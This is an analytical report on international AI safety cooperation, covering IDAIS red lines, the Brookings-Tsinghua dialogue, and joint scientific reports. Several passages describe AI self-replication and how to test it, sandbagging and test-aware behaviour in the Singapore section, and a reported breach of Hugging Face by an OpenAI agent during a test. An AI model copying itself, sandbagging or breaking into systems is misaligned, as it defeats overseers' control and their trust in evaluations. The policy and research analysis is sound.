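| International action | A coordination process | Institutions with powers of enforcement; market access tied to standards | A body of national safety authorities | A body for standards and verification | Shared threat information; coordinated screening of DNA orders |

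The London statement does not use the phrase "red lines", although it had become popular enough elsewhere to name the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines. Yet the statement describes systems that come close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. It says that some frontier models can carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The Oxford statement would require any system that crossed a red line to be shut down, while the London statement calls for delays, identity checks and faster repairs. These demands are more realistic, but they also suggest that the signatories no longer expected anyone to enforce a ban on the capability itself.

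### One red line in practice

The first of the five Beijing red lines forbids AI systems from copying themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. It is one of the clearest, so it is a fair test of whether a regulator could use the red lines.

A model is essentially a large file of numbers, plus software to run it. To copy itself, an AI agent would have to find the file, gain access to another computer, transfer the file and start the model there. The hard part for a closed model is getting the file out of the developer's protected servers. An open-weight model's file is on a public website, so any competent agent with internet access and a way to pay for a server could probably copy the file there and run the model.

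This makes the wording a problem, because the line covers what a system is "able" to do. Read literally, it would ban a capable open-weight agent that had never tried to copy itself. Reading it as a rule about behaviour would avoid this, and the Shanghai statement moved in that direction by asking for red lines on actions. But such a rule is broken only once a copy exists, which may be too late.

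The approval clause is also hard to apply. Developers routinely let an agent start more instances of the same model to share a large task. The operator has approved this and can stop them all, so it should not count. But suppose somebody tells an agent to keep a website running at any cost, and it installs itself on a second server as a backup. That person approved the goal but not the copying. The statement also does not specify whose approval matters, and a criminal who orders an agent to spread itself across other people's computers has explicitly approved the copying.

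A workable definition might be that a system crosses the line when it starts a working copy of itself outside its operator's control and without the operator's permission for that copy. This is narrower than the Beijing text, but two laboratories could probably agree on whether a system had done this.

A self-replication test would put the agent on an isolated network with its own model file and a second computer. To measure ability, the testers tell the agent to copy itself. To measure whether it does so unprompted, they give it an ordinary task and let it discover that it is about to be replaced. The agent fails if a working copy is still running on the second computer after the testers switch off the first. Completing only some of the steps could serve as an early warning of the kind the Venice statement proposed.

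In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for several dangers, including self-replication. The laboratory evaluated 18 leading models against them in an accompanying technical report. This shows that researchers can turn a red line into a test. But a pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because the model may have recognised the test or the testers may have given it poor tools. The Venice statement acknowledges that testing gives only a "coarse-grained" understanding of a model.

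If a model failed, the developer would have to act first, by withholding it or removing the ability, and the national regulator would check. For a model already in use, the Oxford statement requires the shutdown of all copies, with governments cooperating to keep this possible. That could work for a closed model on one company's servers, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. And if a Chinese model copied itself onto a server in Virginia, the Chinese regulator would have no power over the server. The two governments would need to warn each other within hours, and the incident channel announced in September 2026 might handle such cases.

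### The London forecast

The London statement predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within the next year, which runs until April 2027. Texts of this kind rarely set a deadline for their predictions.

The phrase "minimal capacity" could mean little skill or little money. The official Chinese translation refers to actors with extremely limited resources, while Tsinghua's news reports, in both languages, refer to limited technical ability. The difference matters because replacing a team of experts for an unskilled attacker is much more help than saving a brilliant hacker with little money some time. The English and Chinese versions also define non-state actors differently. The Chinese covers people acting without a government's authorisation, while the English covers non-governmental groups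 in general, which could include a private company hacking for a ministry.

"State-level" is vague too. The statement's examples include cyberattacks that shut down hospitals, but criminal gangs were doing that with ransomware years before AI could help them much. Another attack on a hospital would therefore not confirm the forecast. A small group with no expertise breaking into a power grid's control systems through previously unknown flaws would be much better evidence.

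Two later reports are relevant to the forecast. In September 2026, Xiao wrote about the OpenAI agent that reportedly got into Hugging Face's systems during a test. If the account is right, AI can already break into a real company without a human directing it. However, the agent belonged to a leading developer, so the case is not evidence of what amateurs can do. In November, Bessent mentioned attackers using Chinese models, but his remark does not establish how skilled the attackers were or whether the models let them do anything new.

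As of early December 2026, with more than four months left, the forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted. The part about capability looks sound because, according to the signatories, the most advanced models could already do much of this work in April. How quickly the same abilities will reach models that anyone can use remains uncertain. The small gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models suggests that this could take months, not years, if developers with similar models publish the weights. Proof may take longer, because investigators often need a long time to establish who carried out an attack and with what tools.

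### Vague texts and willing signatories

Critics of consensus statements complain that the texts are vague and that the people who sign them were convinced before they arrived. Both criticisms apply in part to IDAIS. The Beijing red lines depend much on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", and two governments could accept all five lines while disagreeing about whether each actual model crosses them. The participants are also not a random sample of experts, which is consistent with the advice of Guest and colleagues, including Heide, on whom to invite.

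The organisers answer the charge of vagueness in the statements themselves. The Beijing text calls its list of red lines "non-exhaustive", promises that future meetings will build on it, and asks for methods to make the lines testable before a system is at real risk of crossing them. The organisers have kept part of that promise. The Venice group worked out who should enforce the lines but did not change them, and said that scientists still needed to build more consensus on them. The London statement is specific enough to be proved wrong.

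A 2025 meeting in Athens shows why it is difficult to agree on precise red lines. Participants discussed a wider range of subjects than IDAIS, including autonomous weapons, human rights and the manipulation of children. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that the specific red lines attracted "notable support" but not full consensus. IDAIS reached agreement among invited participants on a shorter list with looser wording.

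CHAI's press release gives the aims of the first meeting as a shared understanding of the risks, advice to intergovernmental processes and a basis for further cooperation. The organisers never set out to convert sceptics, and agreement among people who were already worried can serve these aims. An American official can learn from the signatures, for instance, that two staff members of a Chinese institute that helps write AI standards were willing to sign a public warning about systems that deceive their makers. How many of their colleagues agree remains unknown, however many famous people signed.

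Better tests would make the statements rely less on reputations. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Tsinghua researcher Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out together which capabilities need testing and what evidence developers should provide before release. Independent checks would have to protect model weights and trade secrets. Dong adds that it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics from technology.

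Politics probably also affects what the statements leave out. The Beijing red lines do not mention autonomous weapons, which interest the armed forces of both the United States and China. The London statement asks governments to keep dangerous cyber capabilities away from criminals and terrorists, but it does not ask the two countries to stop using such capabilities against each other.

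## How a long-running US-China expert channel works: the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, counted 14 rounds by June 2026. Two national teams keep returning to the same questions, and most of what they have published is definitions. Unlike the IDAIS scientists, they do not end each meeting with a signed statement.

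### The teams and their subjects

After a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, Brookings approached Fu Ying about starting a dialogue between the two countries. Xiao described this at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, gave two reasons for it. The first was that without any channel, each country might misread what the other was building and arm itself in response. The second was that the rules on nuclear weapons had begun as understandings between two superpowers before other countries adopted them.

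Kahl leads the American team, which has included former officials, a specialist in war games and at least one person from a frontier AI developer. Tucker Hamilton, who used to run AI testing for the US Air Force, co-chaired one session of the twelfth round in Munich in February 2025, and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic chaired another, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025).

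Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members on the Chinese side, including two retired senior colonels and a professor of military law. It also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The Chinese working group on terminology included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the armed forces. These two professors do not quite fit the definition of Track II, but their participation may be useful to Americans who want to know how the Chinese military thinks.

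The early rounds were about weapons, and the teams discussed how AI systems identify targets, what data developers train them on and how their use can comply with the law of war. In 2023 the teams added international governance to the agenda. By the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, they were discussing loss of control and non-state actors, as Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) reports. The fourteenth, in Munich three months later, added biological risks and how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026). The subjects now overlap heavily with those of IDAIS, but the participants are still mostly security specialists.

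For the first few years the teams published nothing. Meserole credits this privacy, along with dinners and side conversations, for the trust that kept the group going through the pandemic, when it could meet only by video. He also singles out the memos that each team wrote before the early rounds, especially those on how AI systems fail. If American planners believed that the Chinese military did not know how easily image recognition goes wrong, they would expect China to field unreliable weapons soon and would feel pressure to hurry as well. A Chinese memo that lists the same failures weakens that argument for rushing unreliable weapons into use.

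### Agreeing on terms

CISS proposed 64 terms for a joint AI glossary and Brookings proposed 42, with 25 on both lists. The working group still planned a joint glossary in September 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023), but in August 2024 each team published its own definitions under largely matching headings. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) calls the two texts "parallel" and says the American definitions are not official.

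This is less than some descriptions suggest. The CISS report of April 2024 described the 25 overlapping terms as "achieving joint interpretation", and China Daily reported that Kahl had described a shared glossary. Still, a single text might have taken much longer, since Xiao's model, the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022, took ten years.

Two definitions side by side can also be more useful than one vague compromise, because a reader can see where they differ. The Chinese entries below come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and, for loss of control, from its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

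| Term | American definition | Chinese definition | A case that divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once active, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator could override it | No single definition; an "unacceptable" one is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what humans predict | A drone that picks its own targets but that its operator can recall |
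| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have a tested weapon and proper training | Humans confirm at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike | A trained officer launches a tested swarm at a known convoy and confirms nothing afterwards |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | The system does not follow the goals humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and step in | A chatbot that its operator can switch off at any time keeps giving wrong answers |

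The first row matters most for arms control. China calls a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five features, one of which is that it cannot be stopped, and few generals would want such a weapon. An agreement to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" could therefore sound ambitious in Washington while barely restricting the Chinese military. A negotiator who had read both glossaries would know to ask whether the ban covered the drone.

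The Chinese entry on loss of control is broader than the table shows. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote it, includes a case in which terrorists use a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. English speakers would normally call that misuse, since the model may be doing what its user asks. If the two governments promised to report "loss of control" to each other, they could disagree about whether such a case counted.

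Exact numbers don't always help either. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least a fifth of a country's people or makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Most officials would readily call an AI-assisted epidemic that killed a million Americans a catastrophe, but it would fall far short of the first threshold.

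Comparing definitions also exposed a disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. Hass noticed that the Chinese members were more sceptical that it would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting of CISS offered two explanations. She said that Chinese philosophy treats knowledge as endless accumulation, and that Chinese venture capitalists want products that earn money quickly. The second explanation is easier to believe because, according to Xiao, Chinese experts argue fiercely about AGI among themselves. Jacquelyn Schneider, the team's war-game designer, thought the label mattered less than when leaders trust a system enough to let it make strategic decisions.

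### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, usually protection from accidents and faults, and security, protection from people who intend harm. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, argues that this causes constant confusion in standards and risk analysis, and uses Britain's AI Safety Institute as an example. The British government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the two names are usually translated the same way in Chinese.

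Suppose the two governments sign a text that says, "Each side will ensure the safety of its frontier AI models," and the Chinese version uses *anquan* for "safety."

An American safety researcher would probably read this sentence as a promise about the model's behaviour. On that reading, the developer should test whether the model deceives people or resists being switched off, let outsiders repeat the tests and publish the failures. A Chinese cybersecurity official could read it as a promise to protect the model from attackers and stop it from harming the state. That would require the developer to lock away the trained parameters, filter politically dangerous answers and keep foreigners out. Each could faithfully carry out the sentence as they read it. But when the American asks for the Chinese test results, the official may refuse, citing *anquan*, because a list of a model's weaknesses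 would help an attacker.

Translators regularly run into this problem. The English version of a pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 translates *anquan* as "AI safety and security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as a case of imagined agreement, in which Western readers see their own worries in a Chinese text. In Li's entry on loss of control, the word is translated as "safety" in the title of a government framework and as "security" in a phrase about peace.

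The warning is fair, but Chinese documents do not refer only to security. The framework that Li quotes describes AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humanity for control, in terms an IDAIS scientist could have used.

Neither the American glossary nor the first Chinese one has an entry for "safety" or "security". The teams instead defined particular events and properties. With a definition of loss of control that both sides accept, the sentence could become: "Each side will warn the other when a frontier AI system acts against its operator's instructions and the operator cannot stop it." The translator would then not have to interpret *anquan*. The sentence would cover a runaway agent, even if nobody had attacked it, but not a stolen file or a forbidden political answer. Both sides would know before signing that the terrorist's chatbot needed a separate sentence.

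The new wording still leaves open how quickly the warning must come and whether a government would admit to an embarrassing failure, both political questions that a glossary cannot resolve.

Zhao proposes translating "security" as *anbao* and keeping *anquan* mainly for "safety". That could help engineers, but Zhao would leave the names of existing standards and legal terms unchanged, and diplomats are most likely to quote those.

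### Working through a crisis

Schneider introduced scenarios to get people away from prepared remarks. The first were simple written hypotheticals, one of which combined AI with the use of nuclear weapons. She had wondered whether the group was ready for that and found that it was. Later scenarios covered AI-enabled disinformation and the accidental use of conventional weapons.

When the teams began to meet in person again, the scenarios became games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Schneider wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. A Chinese colonel must defend China if a Chinese drone has fired by mistake, but if the drone could belong to anyone, the colonel can admit that the explanation sounds unconvincing and say what evidence would help.

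Either team can propose a scenario. If the Americans keep suggesting failures in command systems and the Chinese keep suggesting something else, each team learns what the other fears before the game starts. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, concluded from the games that AI gives commanders better information faster but also creates uncertainty that can lead to escalation. He recalled that almost everybody kept insisting on human control.

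That is also the method's weakness. Experts in a hotel in Munich have no superiors demanding an answer within ten minutes, and they came because they want to avoid a war, so their behaviour in a game is poor evidence of how a government would behave. Games are better for finding gaps, such as a missing phone number or a term that two players understand differently.

The 2024 Chinese report promised a publication on the scenarios. Two years later, Xiao and colleagues' list of the dialogue's output included project reports and three terminology reports, but no collection of scenarios.

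### Drafting proposals that governments may ignore

In November 2025 members of both teams published *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper in which each contributor writes separately. Melanie Sisson, an American member, presents a model of how an AI-related military crisis unfolds, and Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao each respond to it. Her model has four phases: something starts the crisis, such as a technical fault or a reckless order; a military system acts; the action has effects; and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI systems that can also fail.

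Sisson wants the two countries to decide which causes to deal with first. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the events, which rules out the obvious method of multiplying each event's probability by its seriousness. Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system causes trouble, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sisson concedes there is no reason to trust one method over another. Sun would begin with the technologies closest to use and keep watching the rest.

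Kahl explains why ordinary arms control would be hard to apply to military AI. The same AI software can run on civilian and military networks, and an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether AI controls it. Finding out would require access that exposes military secrets. Most of his proposals therefore need little or no inspection. The two militaries could notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled systems and share their principles for testing these systems, though not the code. He also proposes that the two countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

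One of Kahl's suggestions is that the two governments agree in advance on how to verify voices and texts on crisis lines, and pledge never to imitate each other's communications. This would address the risk of forged messages, such as a fake call from an American admiral to a Chinese commander during a naval standoff. The governments could do this without showing each other their weapons.

His proposal that a human should authorise every use of weapons in routine encounters is harder to check. Sun points out that in many systems the person nominally in control does little more than give formal approval. A state could then formally keep a pledge of human control even if people had little real say over the use of weapons at sea.

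In her reply, Xiao describes the AI rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward", whereas Kahl had looked for steps that would make sense without it. But governments that must trust each other before they take small steps have few ways to begin. Xiao may have come to agree, since she argued in the title of her September 2026 article that the two countries could build AI safety despite their distrust.

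The teams send their ideas to governments, which are not obliged to reply. Before the 2024 Geneva talks, Brookings suggested discussing unintended escalation, attacks on critical infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes used to interfere in politics. The teams had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Biden and Xi endorsed in November 2024.

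### How the participants judge it

Nearly everything known about these meetings comes from people who organise, attend or pay for them. Hass interviewed his colleague Edelman for a Brookings podcast. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, opened the public event of January 2025 and praised the glossary. Outsiders can check the definitions and proposals, but they can't check the claims about trust because the organisers have published no minutes.

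The Americans make fairly modest claims. Edelman defends the dialogue on the grounds that it needs mutual interest but not trust, and that it is deniable. In the podcast, which Brookings released in July 2026, he compares it to a UN group of cybersecurity experts whose conclusions governments could take up or ignore. He does not think a Track II group can ever have more access than officials do, and hopes only that it offers better ideas. Hass thinks progress comes in jumps, which may well be accurate, but this view is also convenient for an organiser, who can explain any unproductive meeting as a lull before the next jump.

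Xiao said in 2025 that the dialogue had achieved its original aims of mutual understanding and trust among the experts. She added that tension between the countries had limited its progress, and that every new round of sanctions made the talks harder. In the 2026 report, she argues that such exchanges remain valuable because they reduce misunderstanding. Sun, in the same report, calls Track II "an important supplementary channel" that can build expert consensus for official talks. Neither the Americans nor the Chinese describe a case in which the dialogue cleared up a misunderstanding that would otherwise have done damage.

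Schneider's most critical remark was that the United States had published policies on military AI for the group to discuss, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China. A dialogue that compares official texts works badly when one government publishes few of them. The Chinese glossary cites a military dictionary and a Chinese working paper for the United Nations, but it describes "meaningful human control" as a concept from scholars' papers and gives the group's own understanding of it.

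Kyle Chan, another Brookings scholar, explained in October 2026 why expert talks cannot replace official ones. He stressed the need for a "green light from the top in China" (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily, 2026).

### What a standing group can do

The two teams in this dialogue can leave a question unfinished and come back to it, which sets the dialogue apart from a gathering like IDAIS more than its size does. The fourteenth round brought together more than 40 people, while 32 signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai.

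They did this for the term "loss of control." The teams discussed the concept in Dubai in November 2025, and CISS published its definition at the end of December. Brookings added one term to its glossary in January 2026, apparently the same one, and the teams went over the differences in Munich in February. Scientists with three days to agree on a statement would more likely have chosen a phrase everybody could accept.

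A bilateral group can also discuss a war between its two countries, which would be awkward in front of Europeans and Canadians and nearly impossible in a text for publication. Retired officers can say which assurances their former colleagues would believe.

But the two teams depend on discretion, so they cannot easily put public pressure on a government or a company. A revised definition of unintentional escalation does not make news the way a warning from Hinton, Yao and Bengio does. IDAIS can also speak with somewhat more authority about dangers to everyone, because its members come from more than two countries. It can move quickly too. The scientists in London wrote and signed their warning within three days, whereas Brookings and CISS needed almost five years to publish their first glossaries.

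The two teams also lack much of the technical expertise their newer subjects require. Officers and diplomats can agree on what it would mean for a model to escape its operators' control, but they need computer scientists to find out whether any model can do it.

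## Joint scientific reports and research agendas

Scientists from rival countries can also cooperate by writing joint assessments of the evidence and leaving policy decisions to governments. This requires less of them than signing an IDAIS statement. A Chinese and an American scientist can agree that the safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, even if their governments disagree over whether to restrict such models.

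The main examples are the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and the reports of a new UN scientific panel.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, later explained that officials had many questions and little agreement on the technical facts (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). The British government commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). After an interim version, the first full edition came out in January 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026 and runs to 220 pages.

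More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for the text. Including advisers, over 100 experts contributed. The writers sent early drafts to specialists in each subject, then a consolidated draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept, so no government could block a sentence.

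Nobody has to agree with the whole report, and a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human existence, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is much more sceptical of such warnings. Where experts disagree, the report can describe a range of possibilities. For example, it states that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

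That range is hard to dispute, but it does little to help officials choose which future to plan for. Bengio says governments should prepare for every plausible one. The 2026 edition also includes more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so governments with opposing policies can support the same text. It notes, for instance, that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so a Chinese official could accept this point and still reject the IDAIS proposal to delay dangerous open-weight releases.

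Even without recommendations, the text is not neutral, because someone has to choose which risks to cover. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most capable models and leaves many broader concerns to others, including the UN panel.

Of the 33 writers besides Bengio, nine work at American universities and only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, is listed with a Chinese organisation. The senior advisers included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI but no Chinese developer. That omission is a weakness in a report on frontier AI, because Chinese developers know best how they test their own models.

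### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, lists 29 countries, plus the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, although people often describe it as backed by more than 30 countries. The list includes China, Britain, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Kenya and Nigeria, but not the United States or Russia.

The 2025 edition had named the US Commerce Department, but Bengio confirmed that the US government declined to sign the second edition after commenting on drafts. The department gave no public explanation. It may have disliked the content, or the administration may have wanted fewer international commitments, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

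The refusal had little effect on the science. American academics still wrote large parts of the report, and Clare presented it at a think tank in Washington a week after publication. It was more awkward politically, since Chinese officials can now point out that their government supports the assessment and the American government does not. But China, like the other governments that backed the report, did so by nominating an adviser, which did not commit it to accepting any finding or changing any policy.

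### The Singapore Consensus

A list of research priorities goes beyond an assessment of evidence by recommending what scientists should work on next. The Singapore government hosted a first conference to draw up such a list in April 2025 and a second on 18–19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that more than 100 people from 13 countries attended the second conference.

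The 14-member steering committee includes all four founders of IDAIS, as well as Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Chris Meserole, one of the American members, helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and now works at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The Singapore conference also did better than most expert dialogues at attracting company staff. The contributors include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Research priorities are probably easier for them to discuss than red lines, because an engineer can say that a test needs improving without committing an employer to pass it. Government bodies from Britain, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea also sent people, as did the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.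 No contributor is listed as affiliated with an American government agency.

The writing team drew up a draft from the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of research priorities, then sent it to the steering committee and the participants. The team revised the draft several times in response to written and in-person comments, looking for points of broad agreement. This method is good at finding research that few people oppose but less good at choosing between projects, and the result has no ranking to guide a funder who can pay for only one.

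The 2025 edition divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds society's resilience, because incidents of misuse and malfunction have shown that prevention alone is not enough. It also has a companion report on AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little human help.

One of the 2026 priorities is to remove dangerous knowledge permanently from open-weight models. A developer might train a model to stop giving useful answers about making a pathogen, but the knowledge may still be there, and someone who downloads the model can retrain it. Casper and Mindermann therefore call for better methods of removal and for tests of whether the knowledge comes back. A tester would retrain the model on relevant material, as an attacker would, and measure how much effort it takes to restore the ability. The removal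 has failed if a few hours of retraining are enough. For now, the safeguard hardest to undo is keeping such material out of the training data.

Another priority is to develop evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Such a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only during the test. One way to check is to give the model the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work, and compare the results. A large difference would be a warning, but, as with the self-replication test, a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one. The Singapore text also asks for secure access for outside evaluators, so that regulators do not have to rely on the developer's own results.

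Casper and Mindermann argue that competitors should share some of this work. They point to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash damages confidence in flying generally. They think the same reasoning applies to some AI risk evaluations, risk-management standards and verification methods, as long as nobody has to reveal sensitive intellectual property. Their strongest point is that an AI incident anywhere can harm people elsewhere and make the public distrust everyone's products. The aviation comparison is a bit generous, though, because aircraft makers have long-established accident investigations and common standards, while American and Chinese AI companies have neither.

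The text also warns about the limits of research, noting that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Better science would not have helped in those cases because the developers lacked a strong enough reason to use those methods.

### The UN scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership and a formal mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can publish shorter thematic briefs between reports. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, which excludes most of what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discuss.

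Guterres noted in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list. No country may have more than two members. The American members are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and the Chinese members are Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

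The United States let the AI panel's founding resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, but demanded a recorded vote on the list of members in February 2026. It lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. China and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, Newsday reported. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" a technology that will decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission added that her government would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent, the Philippine Inquirer reported.

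The complaint about authority is weak, because the panel cannot regulate anything and is not allowed to recommend policy. The complaint about transparency is stronger. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should set its own rules. Britain voted for the members but urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion.

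Oweke has a different concern about independence, that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. This is somewhat at odds with the American fear of authoritarian influence.

The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a UN panel, covers a much wider range of subjects than the International AI Safety Report, including jobs, agriculture, human rights and children. It estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. The panel's members first met in March 2026 and finished the report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect every member to endorse every point. Their first full report is due in 2027.

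A text that 40 people must accept may become bland. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models, apparently in an attempt to be neutral. But Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel's report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, so the criticism applies more to the definition than to the report as a whole.

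### Who controls the texts

| | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors | No government vote; Bengio leads an independent team, and governments nominate only advisers | The organisers, with Singapore's government as host | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who may alter the text | The writers, after review | The writing team, after comments from the committee and participants | The panel's members |
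| Who must respond | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, but the panel must present its annual report to a UN meeting of governments |

None of these arrangements gives governments the control they have over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. Oweke notes that this process takes six or seven years and has become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved a summary line by line can't easily disown it. The AI reports avoid the long negotiation, and governments can ignore them more easily as a result.

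The three projects are also less independent than the table suggests. Bengio chairs one, co-chairs another and sits on the steering committee of the third. Stephen Casper wrote for both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, and two UN panel members were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly. A warning that appears in all three texts therefore does not amount to three separate confirmations.

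The reports don't always express the same confidence, though. The Singapore text warns that a major biological attack with AI's help "may be possible within months or years". The UN panel agrees that AI is lowering the expertise such an attack requires, but says it cannot yet judge confidently how great the danger from non-state actors actually is. The two positions are compatible, but an official who read only the Singapore text would come away with a greater sense of urgency than one who read only the UN panel's report. The difference may arise because specialists in AI safety dominated the Singapore meeting, while the UN panel draws on many fields.

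### Reports on a moving target

Critics say that reports like these are out of date by the time anyone reads them. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a year-old figure would be too low by a factor of three to eight. Consistent with this, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

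The writers accept the criticism. They argued in October 2025 that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", as the news site Transformer noted in its interview with Bengio, and they published two interim updates between the first and second editions. With an update every six months, the same figure would be too low by a factor of only two or three. Other parts of the reports age more slowly. For example, an explanation of why nobody can recall an open-weight model will still be correct when every benchmark score is obsolete.

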